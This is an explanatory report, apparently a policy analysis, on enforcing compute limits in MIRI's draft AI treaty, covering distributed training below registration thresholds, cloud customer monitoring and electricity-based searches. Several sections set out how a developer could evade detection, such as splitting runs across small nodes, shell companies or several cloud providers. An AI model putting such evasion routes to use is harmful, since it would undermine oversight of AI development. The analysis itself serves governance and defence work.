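The treaty would also ban or supervise research on subjects including more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, faster AI chips, and distributed training that could take place outside monitored sites. People could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

This part of the draft responds to the falling amount of computing needed to train AI. If the amount needed for a given capability drops threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and the level of a gaming computer after roughly four. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they write that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. They propose monitoring AI researchers so that governments don't have to monitor everyone who owns a computer.

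American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked on related ones. The researchers' home government might sit in to prevent misconduct. States could also track where the researchers worked and place auditors in companies that seemed risky. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds interviews with people close to the researchers and stings in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project. It warns that secret research projects would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because their only inputs with much physical presence are chips and data centres, and they need relatively few of them.

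The number of people followed depends on where officials draw the boundary. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The drafters hope to follow only the thousands or tens of thousands with the skills to advance the field. That would be manageable, but they also worry about new approaches that need few chips, which would give officials a continuing reason to widen the group.

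The owner of a gaming computer would notice very little at first. According to MIRI, an H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer hardware, so one gaming computer would need one to three years to reach even 10^22 FLOP. The owner could still download and adapt existing models without telling anyone. New models would stop getting much better, and graphics cards might too, because the draft's definition of AI chips includes them.

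The owner could no longer freely join a volunteer project, though. The Pluralis network, with a combined speed of about 28 H100s, would be a covered cluster. A literal reading would also cover Folding@home, which has nothing to do with training AI, and an internet café with 200 gaming computers. It would also require two weeks' notice before someone sold a second-hand graphics card. The drafters clearly don't intend this, since they expect only a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and decided against registering every loose chip. But much of what the treaty covers depends on the exact definition of an AI chip, which they leave to an annex that nobody has written.

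### Whether nodes below the line could break the ban

Rahman, who works at the same institute as the drafters, simulated a well-funded developer who keeps every node at or below 16 H100-equivalents and connects them at 100 megabits per second, an ordinary broadband speed. The central equation is

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_throughput is the number of operations the chips perform for training. C_local is the number that would have achieved the same progress in a single cluster. The efficiency η lies between 0 and 1 and is itself a product:

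η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the loss from letting the copies of the model train alone between exchanges, which costs about 2 to 10%.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates, about 1%.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging many copies that have moved in different directions. It ranges from 0.90 for a few nodes down to 0.15 for hundreds, and usually matters most.
- η_act applies only when a model is too big for one node and has to be divided among several. Otherwise it equals 1.

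Rahman multiplies C_local by one more factor, χ, to get what he calls quality-adjusted compute. A model that has to fit into a small node's memory may be too small for the amount of text it trains on, in which case a better-proportioned model would have reached the same quality with fewer operations.

| Limit passed | Nodes | Cost of hardware | FLOP for an equally good model in one well-planned run |
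| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 (draft treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last line poses little practical threat to SB 53. A developer would spend $3.8 billion to escape a law whose fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and a normal run could match the resulting model with a fifth of the computing. The first line is much more serious for the treaty, since two rooms of legal, unregistered hardware could break its main prohibition.

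The cost estimates may even be too high, because Rahman counts a limit as passed when C_local reaches it, while the laws also count the wasted operations. With 34 nodes, η is 0.37, so the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations and cross the European threshold long before the run ends.

All these runs last about two years. Rahman takes this from a model by researchers at Epoch AI, in which a very long run is pointless if someone who starts later with better chips, methods and funding would overtake it. The longest worthwhile run is

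T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware value for money, software efficiency and spending. At present rates T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the treaty hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which gives 740 days. By slowing everyone else down, the treaty would make a slow, secret run more worthwhile. It would also take about two years to find the smallest clusters, by the drafters' own timetable, so such a run might finish before the search did.

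Most of these figures are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, and extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. He considers it well established that distributed runs can cross the thresholds, but not the exact numbers beyond 10^26 FLOP. The two-node result needs the least extrapolation, because experiments have often used two copies and Covenant-72B is close in size to the simulated 91-billion-parameter model.

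Some of the simulation's assumptions also make evasion look easier than it would be. It assumes that all nodes finish their work at the same moment and that good training text is unlimited, although the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens. Rahman adds that the configurations would still exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins in six months, but that can be true only of the larger networks measured against the lower limits. By his figures, the two-node run would reach only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in six months, well below the ban's threshold.

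### The memory rule

The draft treaty measures clusters only by speed, and some chips have far more memory relative to their speed than the H100. A node built from such chips can stay below 16 H100-equivalents while holding a much larger model, which avoids much of the loss in quality. Rahman therefore recommends also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

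MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced the change in April and said that it would nearly double the cost of evasion. The paper that followed in May puts the increase at roughly 50% for a 10^25 FLOP model, which would raise the cost from $31 million to about $46 million. The largest model that fits on an unregistered node falls from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and a developer needs about five times as many nodes for a model of the same quality. The increase in nodes matters more than the increase in cost, because a developer who could afford $31 million could probably afford $46 million.

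The rule does little about the two-node run. It covers only clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Rahman's cheapest way past 10^24 FLOP already uses nodes with exactly that amount.

Rahman expects little burden on anyone else, because research workstations and standard eight-chip Nvidia H100 servers have at most half that much memory. But chips have been gaining memory quickly. A server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips has 1,536 gigabytes, so it would need registering even though it is only about as fast as 11 H100s. Rahman also says that rendering farms would be exempt because their graphics cards use a different kind of memory, but the amended definition that MIRI published refers to "accelerator memory" in general, so 54 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would make a covered cluster.

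### Which countermeasures might work

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work if a government managed to introduce them, and by how much they would burden people who are not training anything illegal.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
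| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are his own judgement and aren't based on any trial or data set. He doesn't say how much better "high" is than "medium".

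He rejects bandwidth caps because there are too many broadband customers to check. Each node would need less capacity than an average American household already has, so caps low enough to matter would slow home connections intolerably for everyone else. He also advises against monitoring traffic, which would work badly because nearly all of it is encrypted, leaving only its volume and route to study. His advice is useful to anyone worried about surveillance, because these two measures would reach into the most homes.

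A chip registry helps against distributed training because spreading out a run wastes computing, so the developer has to obtain more chips. It would be more effective if chips could report their own location, but most chips already sold can't do this reliably. The registry would also miss some chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves around a million. That is only 5% of the total, but if they were H100s, they would be enough for 62,500 nodes of 16 chips, and the 34-node run needs only 544 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

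Whistleblowers are a greater danger to a distributed run than to a normal one, because someone has to install and maintain the equipment at every node. The treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with their families. Confidentiality agreements would not bind them, and states would offer them asylum. Rahman models the rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. He also points to a bill the US Senate passed in 2026 that would do the same for reports of smuggled AI chips.

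The rating against states is low because a government has so much power over its own citizens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a state might block or alter a whistleblower's messages as well as punish the sender. Ordinary encryption wouldn't protect someone with a camera in their room and a computer the state has tampered with. Among other measures, the paper suggests having every employee visit the foreign inspectors for the same length of time, so that a long conversation doesn't reveal who the whistleblower is.

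Challenge inspections are visits to a suspected site at short notice. Under the treaty, a country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch it and search people and vehicles that left. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year, although its own police could search more often under domestic law. Rahman rates these visits moderately effective, because evidence found at one node may lead to the others.

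The treaty's inspections would probably be weakest against the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. The Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and those two countries are its initial members, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, an inspection requested by a member state goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no member state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Rahman cites as precedent the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other, up to 18 a year, but those mostly covered sites that the host country had already declared.

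He also recommends financial intelligence, although it isn't in his table. Investigators would look for unexplained chip purchases. A private company would find it very hard to hide buying the $441 million of hardware needed for a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B. The $1.6 million for the two-node run would be easier to hide, because thousands of ordinary businesses spend that much on computers.

### How exposure grows with the number of nodes

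Several of these measures depend on the same advantage: a developer with many nodes has to keep all of them secret, and investigators need to find only one. If each node has an independent chance p of exposure during the run, the chance that at least one of n nodes comes to light is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Nodes | What the run would match or pass | P if p = 1% | P if p = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
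| 2 | The treaty's ban | 2% | 0.2% |
| 34 | The EU threshold | 29% | 3% |
| 101 | GPT-4 | 64% | 10% |
| 625 | Llama 3.1-405B | 99.8% | 46% |

The 1% is only an example, and nobody has measured the real figure. Still, the memory rule could matter. If it forced a developer to use 170 nodes instead of 34, the chance of exposure at 1% per node would rise from 29% to 82%. By the same calculation, the method gives almost no protection at 10^24 FLOP, the limit the treaty is supposed to enforce.

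The nodes would probably not be independent. They might share a supplier, a bank account or a technician who services thirty of them. In the extreme case, where all the nodes are discovered together or not at all, the chance of exposure is 1% however many there are. Investigators may also be wrong about a whole method of detection. Suppose their methods are equally likely to find 2% of such nodes or none. The average is still 1%, but the chance of exposing the 625-node run falls from 99.8% to about 50%. A government that runs the operation itself could create this situation by intimidating everyone who works on it.

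Finding one node also might not expose the whole run, because each node is legal on its own and Rahman isn't certain that a regulator could prove it belonged to a larger network. With newer training methods, a run can continue after losing some nodes, so he advises inspectors to visit suspected sites at the same time.

### Objections to so low a limit

At half their 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform as many operations as the largest known run, so a critic could call them harmless next to the clusters at leading companies. A limit of 64 would spare more universities and start-ups. But at the speed the drafters assume, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, so the higher limit makes sense only if the treaty also raises the ban's threshold.

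The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that makes MIRI's case for a halt, answers that if the limit is too low, a few people can't pursue interesting projects, but if it is too high, everyone dies. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the site, suggests a limit of only about eight H100s. Anyone who accepts those stakes will prefer a low limit, but the same argument supports a limit of four chips, or one, and doesn't show how low is low enough. The treaty's drafters stop at 16 partly because they don't think states could enforce a much lower limit.

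Others object to the surveillance, and some have called Plan A, the proposal for an internationally monitored pause, a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies by comparing Plan A's chip rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, secure their stock and accept inspections, and hardly anyone else is affected. The comparison works well for chip makers and large data centres, which are Plan A's main concern and also account for most of the chips under MIRI's treaty. It works less well for the search for 16-chip clusters, because the police would be looking for a few hidden offenders among many legal owners. That is closer to enforcing cocaine laws, which the essay itself blames for no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches.

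Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument is strong for readers who expect such a system soon. Readers who don't would see the treaty's powers as a definite harm, accepted to prevent a speculative one.

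The drafters suggest three safeguards: narrow powers, control shared among several states, and transparency. The treaty text includes some of this, such as duties to protect confidential information. But only states can use the dispute procedure, so a lab that thinks officials took its chips unfairly would have to rely on its own country's courts, although researchers can ask the Technical Body what is forbidden. The drafters also mention that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. That precedent shows such monitoring is feasible, but it will do little to reassure the people who raise this objection.

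The political scientist Milton Mueller rejects the whole approach. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. He would be right if home computers became sufficient for training. The treaty's drafters more or less agree, since their research ban is meant to prevent that outcome.

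How long that would take without a ban is very uncertain. At the 1.5-fold yearly gain that small models have shown, the work of 16 H100s would fit on a gaming computer in about ten years, or about four at the threefold rate the drafters assumed. A month after they published the treaty, their own team at MIRI released *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its estimate of how quickly later developers can match an existing capability is far above most others. If it were correct, the 16-chip line would be out of date in about a year, before states had finished looking for the clusters.

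## Cloud companies as monitors of their customers

A developer who needs AI chips for a few months can rent them from a cloud company instead of buying them. The company already knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer rents and how heavily those chips are used. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments use this knowledge by having cloud companies verify the identities of their large customers and report the biggest AI jobs, much as banks report large cash transactions.

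### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies protect customers' models from theft, keep records, check what customers say about their computing jobs, and cut off those who break the rules. The companies already have most of the information this requires, because they use it for billing and maintenance.

| Information | Does the cloud company have it? |
| --- | --- |
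| Customer's identity, payment details and internet addresses | Yes |
| Number and type of chips, and length of the rental | Yes |
| Electricity use, and traffic between machines and to the outside | Yes |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some companies do |
| Customer's code, training data and settings | No |

Cloud companies could probably use the information they have to distinguish a large training run from a model answering questions, and to estimate how many operations the run used. They couldn't tell what the model was for. For example, they couldn't have checked whether a job was subject to Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models without looking at the customer's data.

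Heim and colleagues want to limit the intrusion. Their scheme targets customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Spot checks, like selective tax audits, might be enough for less risky work, and the cloud company could keep detailed records to itself unless investigators needed them.

Cloud companies would not always be neutral monitors. Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, Amazon and Google have partnerships with Anthropic, and Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would extend the rules to in-house computing, but a company's reports on itself or a close partner are a weaker check than its reports on unrelated customers.

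### The American rule that never took effect

The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a "know your customer" rule for American cloud companies in January 2024. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of any foreigner who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer. They would also have had to record payment details and the time and internet address of each login, and keep those records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

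The rule mainly targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, so it also covered ordinary computing and free trials. American customers were exempt, but to find out who was American, a company would have had to collect identifying information from everyone who opened an account.

Under a separate part of the proposal, a cloud company that learned that a foreign customer's job could train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it. Training by American developers would not have had to be reported. The report would have given the estimated number of operations, the dates, the type of chip and how the developer protected the model's weights. The department left the definition of a large model to later rules.

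The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, pointed out that other industries already had similar customer checks. The Record reported that cloud companies objected to the cost and said sophisticated customers would easily fool them with false identities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought good security practice would work better than identity checks. ITIF, a technology think tank, complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little evidence that such a rule was necessary or would work, nearly a decade after declaring a national emergency over cyberattacks.

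The proposal was still not final in May 2026. It relied on two executive orders, one on AI and one on cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. A later presidential notice on govinfo, the government's publications site, still refers to the cyberattack order and doesn't mention a revocation, so part of the legal basis seems to survive. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to deal with split training runs.

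A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres anywhere that use advanced American chips must investigate who owns their customers. They need a licence to supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China and certain other countries. The threshold for a licence is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% of their rated speed.

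The new rule adds up computing across linked data centres, which makes it harder to split a job among one operator's sites. A customer who rented from several unconnected companies might still stay below the threshold at each. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, which cloud companies normally can't see.

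### Sorting the jobs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a method for detecting compute structuring. A developer might run the parts of a job at the same time under different accounts, run them one after another and pass on the half-trained model each time, or disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

Their method depends on five assumptions:

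- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model.
- Those companies can record the measurements they need without reading code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a central regulator.
- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, since a model that takes three years or more would be out of date.

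A first procedure classifies each job by its total computation, its speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between its machines. A job counts as "training" if the customer says so or if it reaches the thresholds for all three measures. It is "potentially training" if it reaches only one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none.

For a law with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging single jobs at 10^24, because many smaller jobs can add up to a large one. They would set the speed threshold so low that anyone below it would need three or four years to train a leading model. Taking three years,

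10^26 FLOP / 3 years ≈ 10^18 operations per second

which is the rated speed of about 1,060 H100s. The bandwidth threshold would match the fast links in leading AI clusters.

Disguising a training job doesn't help much against this procedure. A developer can add fake internet traffic or pointless calculations, but can't remove the operations that training requires, so the job still crosses the thresholds.

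### Adding them up

A second procedure checks all of one customer's flagged jobs together, over every period between the start of the earliest and the end of the last. It adds up jobs that follow one another, adds up simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, and then combines the two kinds. If the total computing or the combined speed is too high, an inspector takes a closer look.

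Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 FLOP without reporting it. It rents 4,000 H100s and divides the run into fifty jobs of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each. At full rated speed a job takes just under six days, so the whole run takes about 290 days. A company that looked only for single jobs of 10^26 FLOP would find nothing, since each job is fifty times too small. But each is twice the size at which Seferis and Fist would flag it, so all fifty go on the list:

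50 × 2 × 10^24 = 10^26

If the regulator relied only on this total, it would not discover the run until the last job finished, unless the developer had booked the jobs in advance. Under the speed test, the first job is enough to prompt an inspection, because the cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second, four times the threshold.

If the developer places ten of the jobs with each of five cloud companies, no company handles more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and somebody has to combine their records to find the total. Seferis and Fist suggest that companies could protect privacy by reporting customer codes instead of legal names. But all five would have to use the same code for the same customer, so someone would have to hold a register connecting each code to a person or company.

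### Where the method would miss a run

Nobody has tried the method on real workloads. Seferis and Fist show how it should work if their assumptions hold, and they note that the public data sets of cloud jobs don't represent the training of leading models.

The second procedure starts from a single customer's identity. If the developer in the example used fifty shell companies, each would appear to have run one job of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The speed test would still catch those jobs because each uses 4,000 chips at once, but it would miss much smaller jobs.

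A single server with eight B200 chips, like those used for Covenant-72B, is equivalent to about 18 H100s. That is far below the speed threshold, and a job on one server has no links to other machines in its cluster. Even at full speed for 18 months, the server would perform only 8.5 × 10^23 operations, so the first procedure would label the job "non-training" and the second would never add it to other jobs. About 290 such servers running at 40% of their rated speed would together perform 10^26 FLOP in the same period. By Epoch AI's rule for the losses from splitting a run, the resulting model would be about as good as one trained with a third of that compute in an unsplit run.

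The regulator could close this gap by adding up everything each customer rents, whatever its label. The 290 servers would cost about $190 million, which is hard to overlook. To avoid notice, the developer would have to spread the cost over many false identities, so the method depends heavily on the identity checks that American cloud companies resisted.

Newer training runs over the internet weaken another part of the argument. Seferis and Fist doubted that training over slow connections would work for large models, because the experiments they cite used four servers and models with at most 1 billion parameters. Covenant-72B had 72 times as many parameters, but its training used only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. Their doubt therefore remains reasonable for the very largest runs, but not for runs near the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

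Seferis and Fist name one case in which their method would fail: separate jobs that can train together while exchanging almost no data. Covenant-72B exchanged far more data than that, and a cloud company could have measured its traffic. But Seferis and Fist would set their data threshold a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of an ordinary run, and Covenant-72B's uploads were thousands of times smaller than an ordinary run's. The threshold would probably have to be lower than they envisaged, and more backups and video services would then exceed it.

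The updates went through Cloudflare's storage, so a cloud company would have seen each server communicating with Cloudflare, as many legitimate servers do. It might have found no direct traffic between the servers. Storage companies would have to share their records too.

Reinforcement learning causes a different difficulty, because some machines may only generate attempts at problems, as most did in INTELLECT-2. A cloud company would see a model producing text on such a machine, just as it would if the model were answering customers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder. It also reports that Heim and another researcher, Konstantin Pilz, consider fears about split training runs overstated, because only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a leading model and those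 companies could share information.

### Lower limits and more false alarms

Seferis and Fist would rather investigate many harmless jobs than miss a dangerous one. They think this is acceptable because only a few companies can afford to train leading models. That is plausible for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but if the legal limit is lowered and the thresholds for single jobs fall in proportion, the method soon covers much smaller customers.

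| Legal limit | Size at which a single job is flagged | Rental cost of such a job | Speed threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | $770,000 | 1,060 H100s |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | $77,000 | 106 H100s |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | $7,700 | 11 H100s |

The costs assume a price of $50 an hour for eight B200s. They also assume that the chips run at full rated speed, because Seferis and Fist count what the rented chips could do rather than what they did.

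At the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, using separate servers would no longer keep a developer under the speed threshold, because a single server with eight B200s already exceeds it. But everyone else who rented such a server, even for an hour, would also be flagged. If the roughly 20 million AI chips produced so far were all H100s for rent, at most 19,000 customers at a time could exceed the highest speed threshold in the table, while nearly 2 million could exceed the lowest.

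A pattern of sequential jobs would be weak evidence that a customer was trying to evade detection. Developers routinely save a half-trained model and resume training later, because machines fail or the budget runs out. A university group might train one model in twenty separate jobs, running each one when its cloud company had cheap spare capacity.

### Why a cloud company sees more than an internet carrier

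Rahman gives traffic monitoring a low rating, while Seferis and Fist use the amount of data that jobs exchange, but they have different observers in mind. An internet carrier that sees large encrypted transfers at regular intervals can tell little about what they are for.

A cloud company can't read the data either, but it owns the machines at one or both ends of the connection. It knows that they contain AI chips, that the chips have been busy for months, and who is paying. It needs the traffic only to help decide whether two suspicious jobs belong together, and it can do this without inspecting anyone's home connection.

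Cloud companies have this advantage only when developers rent chips from them. Rahman's simulated developer buys chips and installs them in its own rooms, so no cloud company has records of the training run. Strict monitoring of rentals might lead a determined developer to do the same, while cloud companies would continue to monitor customers with nothing to hide.

### What banks' experience suggests

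Banks' efforts to detect structured cash deposits give some idea of how such monitoring works at scale. For decades, American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They add up a customer's cash deposits over a day, so two deposits of $6,000 at different branches count as $12,000. To spot longer patterns, such as $9,500 every Tuesday, they rely on software and attentive staff. They then file a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN collects reports from every bank in one database, the kind of central record that Seferis and Fist's method needs.

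FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, along with more than 20 million reports of large cash transactions. As far as banks can tell, investigators follow up on few of the suspicious-activity reports. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank, about 4% of these reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19 banks, investigators followed up on roughly one alert in 600.

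Banks have an interest in showing that the system is wasteful, and they don't see every use of a report, because investigators can search the database without contacting them, sometimes years later. The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has said that more than 80% of the cases it recommends for prosecution involve someone named in a bank report. The records are clearly useful once investigators have a suspect, but much less useful on their own for finding one, and a regulator looking for a secret training run would often start without a suspect.

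Structuring is a crime in the United States even when the money was earned legally. In 2013 the IRS seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and kept her deposits below $10,000 because she thought this saved the bank paperwork. Prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring seizures and found that the money came from legal sources in about 90% of them. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

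The system has also spread to new businesses. Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) describes anti-money-laundering and customer-identification rules that American regulators proposed in 2026 for companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens with a value tied to a currency. The same regulators also proposed revising their requirements for banks.

Monitoring the few customers who can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP would be easier than monitoring bank accounts, because an official could telephone each of them and ask what they were training. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, cloud companies would be in a position more like that of banks, which risk heavy penalties for failing to file a required report and almost none for filing an unnecessary one. A cautious company would report the university group with twenty pieces of a model, or close its account. If the rules followed banking law,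 the company could not tell the group about the report.

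## Searching homes by their electricity use: cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners

A developer that installs its own chips can avoid the cloud companies, but it still needs electricity, and most buildings have a meter. For decades, American police have used electricity records to search for hidden cannabis farms, and Malaysia's national power company looks for cryptocurrency mines in much the same way. Like a small AI cluster, both kinds of site run hot, use a lot of power and fit inside an ordinary house.

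A cluster of sixteen H100s draws about 20 kilowatts (kW) at full load. Training usually draws somewhat less, but air conditioning makes up much of the difference. An average American home uses around 10,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, an average of 1.2 kW. The cluster uses about as much electricity as 17 homes, or about 14,600 kWh a month, which would cost around $2,500.

### A thermal camera outside the house

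In January 1992 a federal agent parked near Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, and pointed a thermal camera at it. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the house and much hotter than the neighbouring homes. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills, and agents found more than 100 cannabis plants.

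In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search, for which police would normally need a warrant. The rule applies when the government uses a device that is "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going inside. The government argued that the camera merely recorded heat leaving the building. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that even this could reveal private matters, such as when someone takes a bath. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that a neighbour can see snow melting faster on one roof than on another, and thought that heat outside a house was as public as smoke.

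The cluster would give off about as much heat as a household furnace at full power, day and night, all year. A thermal camera could probably detect this heat, or at least the extra air conditioners. But American police need a warrant before they scan a home, so they can use the camera to confirm a suspicion but not to scan whole streets for suspects. Warehouses probably have less protection, because the Supreme Court based this rule on the privacy of the home. In 1986 it had let the government photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant.

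### When reading a meter counts as a search

*Kyllo* did not stop police from using electricity bills. When the case was decided, a bill usually gave one monthly total, but smart meters now record consumption every hour or even every few minutes. Appliances have recognisable patterns of use, so these records can show a good deal about a household. Franklin (2021) says in the *North Carolina Law Review* that a trained reader could tell whether someone was home on a particular day, or even which film they watched a year ago.

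A federal appeals court considered such records in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (Kanne, 2018). Naperville, a city in Illinois, owns its electricity company, which recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. A residents' group sued, and the court agreed that collecting the data was a search, because the readings revealed what happened inside people's homes. But it found the search reasonable without a warrant, since the city was trying to run its grid better and wasn't looking for crimes. The court added that it might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easier for police to obtain.

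Franklin thinks the court played down how much the data reveals. The legal scholar Orin Kerr explains in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* (2018) that the ruling treats the readings as a search at least until smart meters come into general public use. Most American homes now have one, so the ruling may weaken with time.

### How Sacramento looked for growers

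The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned electricity company in California, installed smart meters between 2009 and 2011, saying they would improve service and lower energy use. In about 2014 a police captain arranged for SMUD to supply lists of customers who used a lot of power. The City of Sacramento (2025), which defended the programme in court, said illegal growing had brought violent crime and dangerous wiring into residential areas. It also said that police who waited for complaints would often arrive after a fire or a shooting.

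The city's filing describes the process as it worked from 2023:

1. About every three months, a civilian police employee asked SMUD for all residential customers in certain zip codes who had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month.
2. The police removed addresses outside the city and returned the list.
3. SMUD searched the remaining customers' records for a load that stayed on for 12 or 18 hours a day. Growers typically give young cannabis plants 18 hours of light and mature ones 12.
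4. Customers who had used less than 8,000 kWh generally received a letter that gave them 30 days to correct any violation. If they didn't reply, the police usually asked for newer data and investigated if the pattern continued.
5. Above 8,000 kWh, the police generally skipped the letter. They looked at the house from outside and checked sources such as Google Maps, and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

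The threshold fell from 7,000 kWh in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued to stop the programme. EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), which the city also signed, summarises police request forms that show intermediate thresholds of 5,000 and 4,000. The city says the threshold fell because growers had switched to more efficient equipment to avoid detection. Compute thresholds have the same problem, and lowering the electricity threshold brought in more and more ordinary households. The final threshold was only about three times the average home's use, and EFF reports that one SMUD analyst admitted to using 3,500 kWh in a month.

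### Who ended up on the lists

SMUD passed more than 33,000 tips to police over about a decade. It has some 650,000 customers, so it sent about one tip a year for every 200 of them. Some areas had far more tips than others. In April 2018 SMUD listed 403 addresses in one zip code, and about a month later it listed 369 there.

SMUD's staff sometimes expressed great confidence that customers were growing cannabis, and labelled all 222 addresses on a 2016 list "growing". But in its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), SMUD told the court that its meters can't identify devices and that anyone who explains a usage pattern without seeing the equipment is guessing. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that searches turned up fish tanks, medical devices and cryptocurrency miners.

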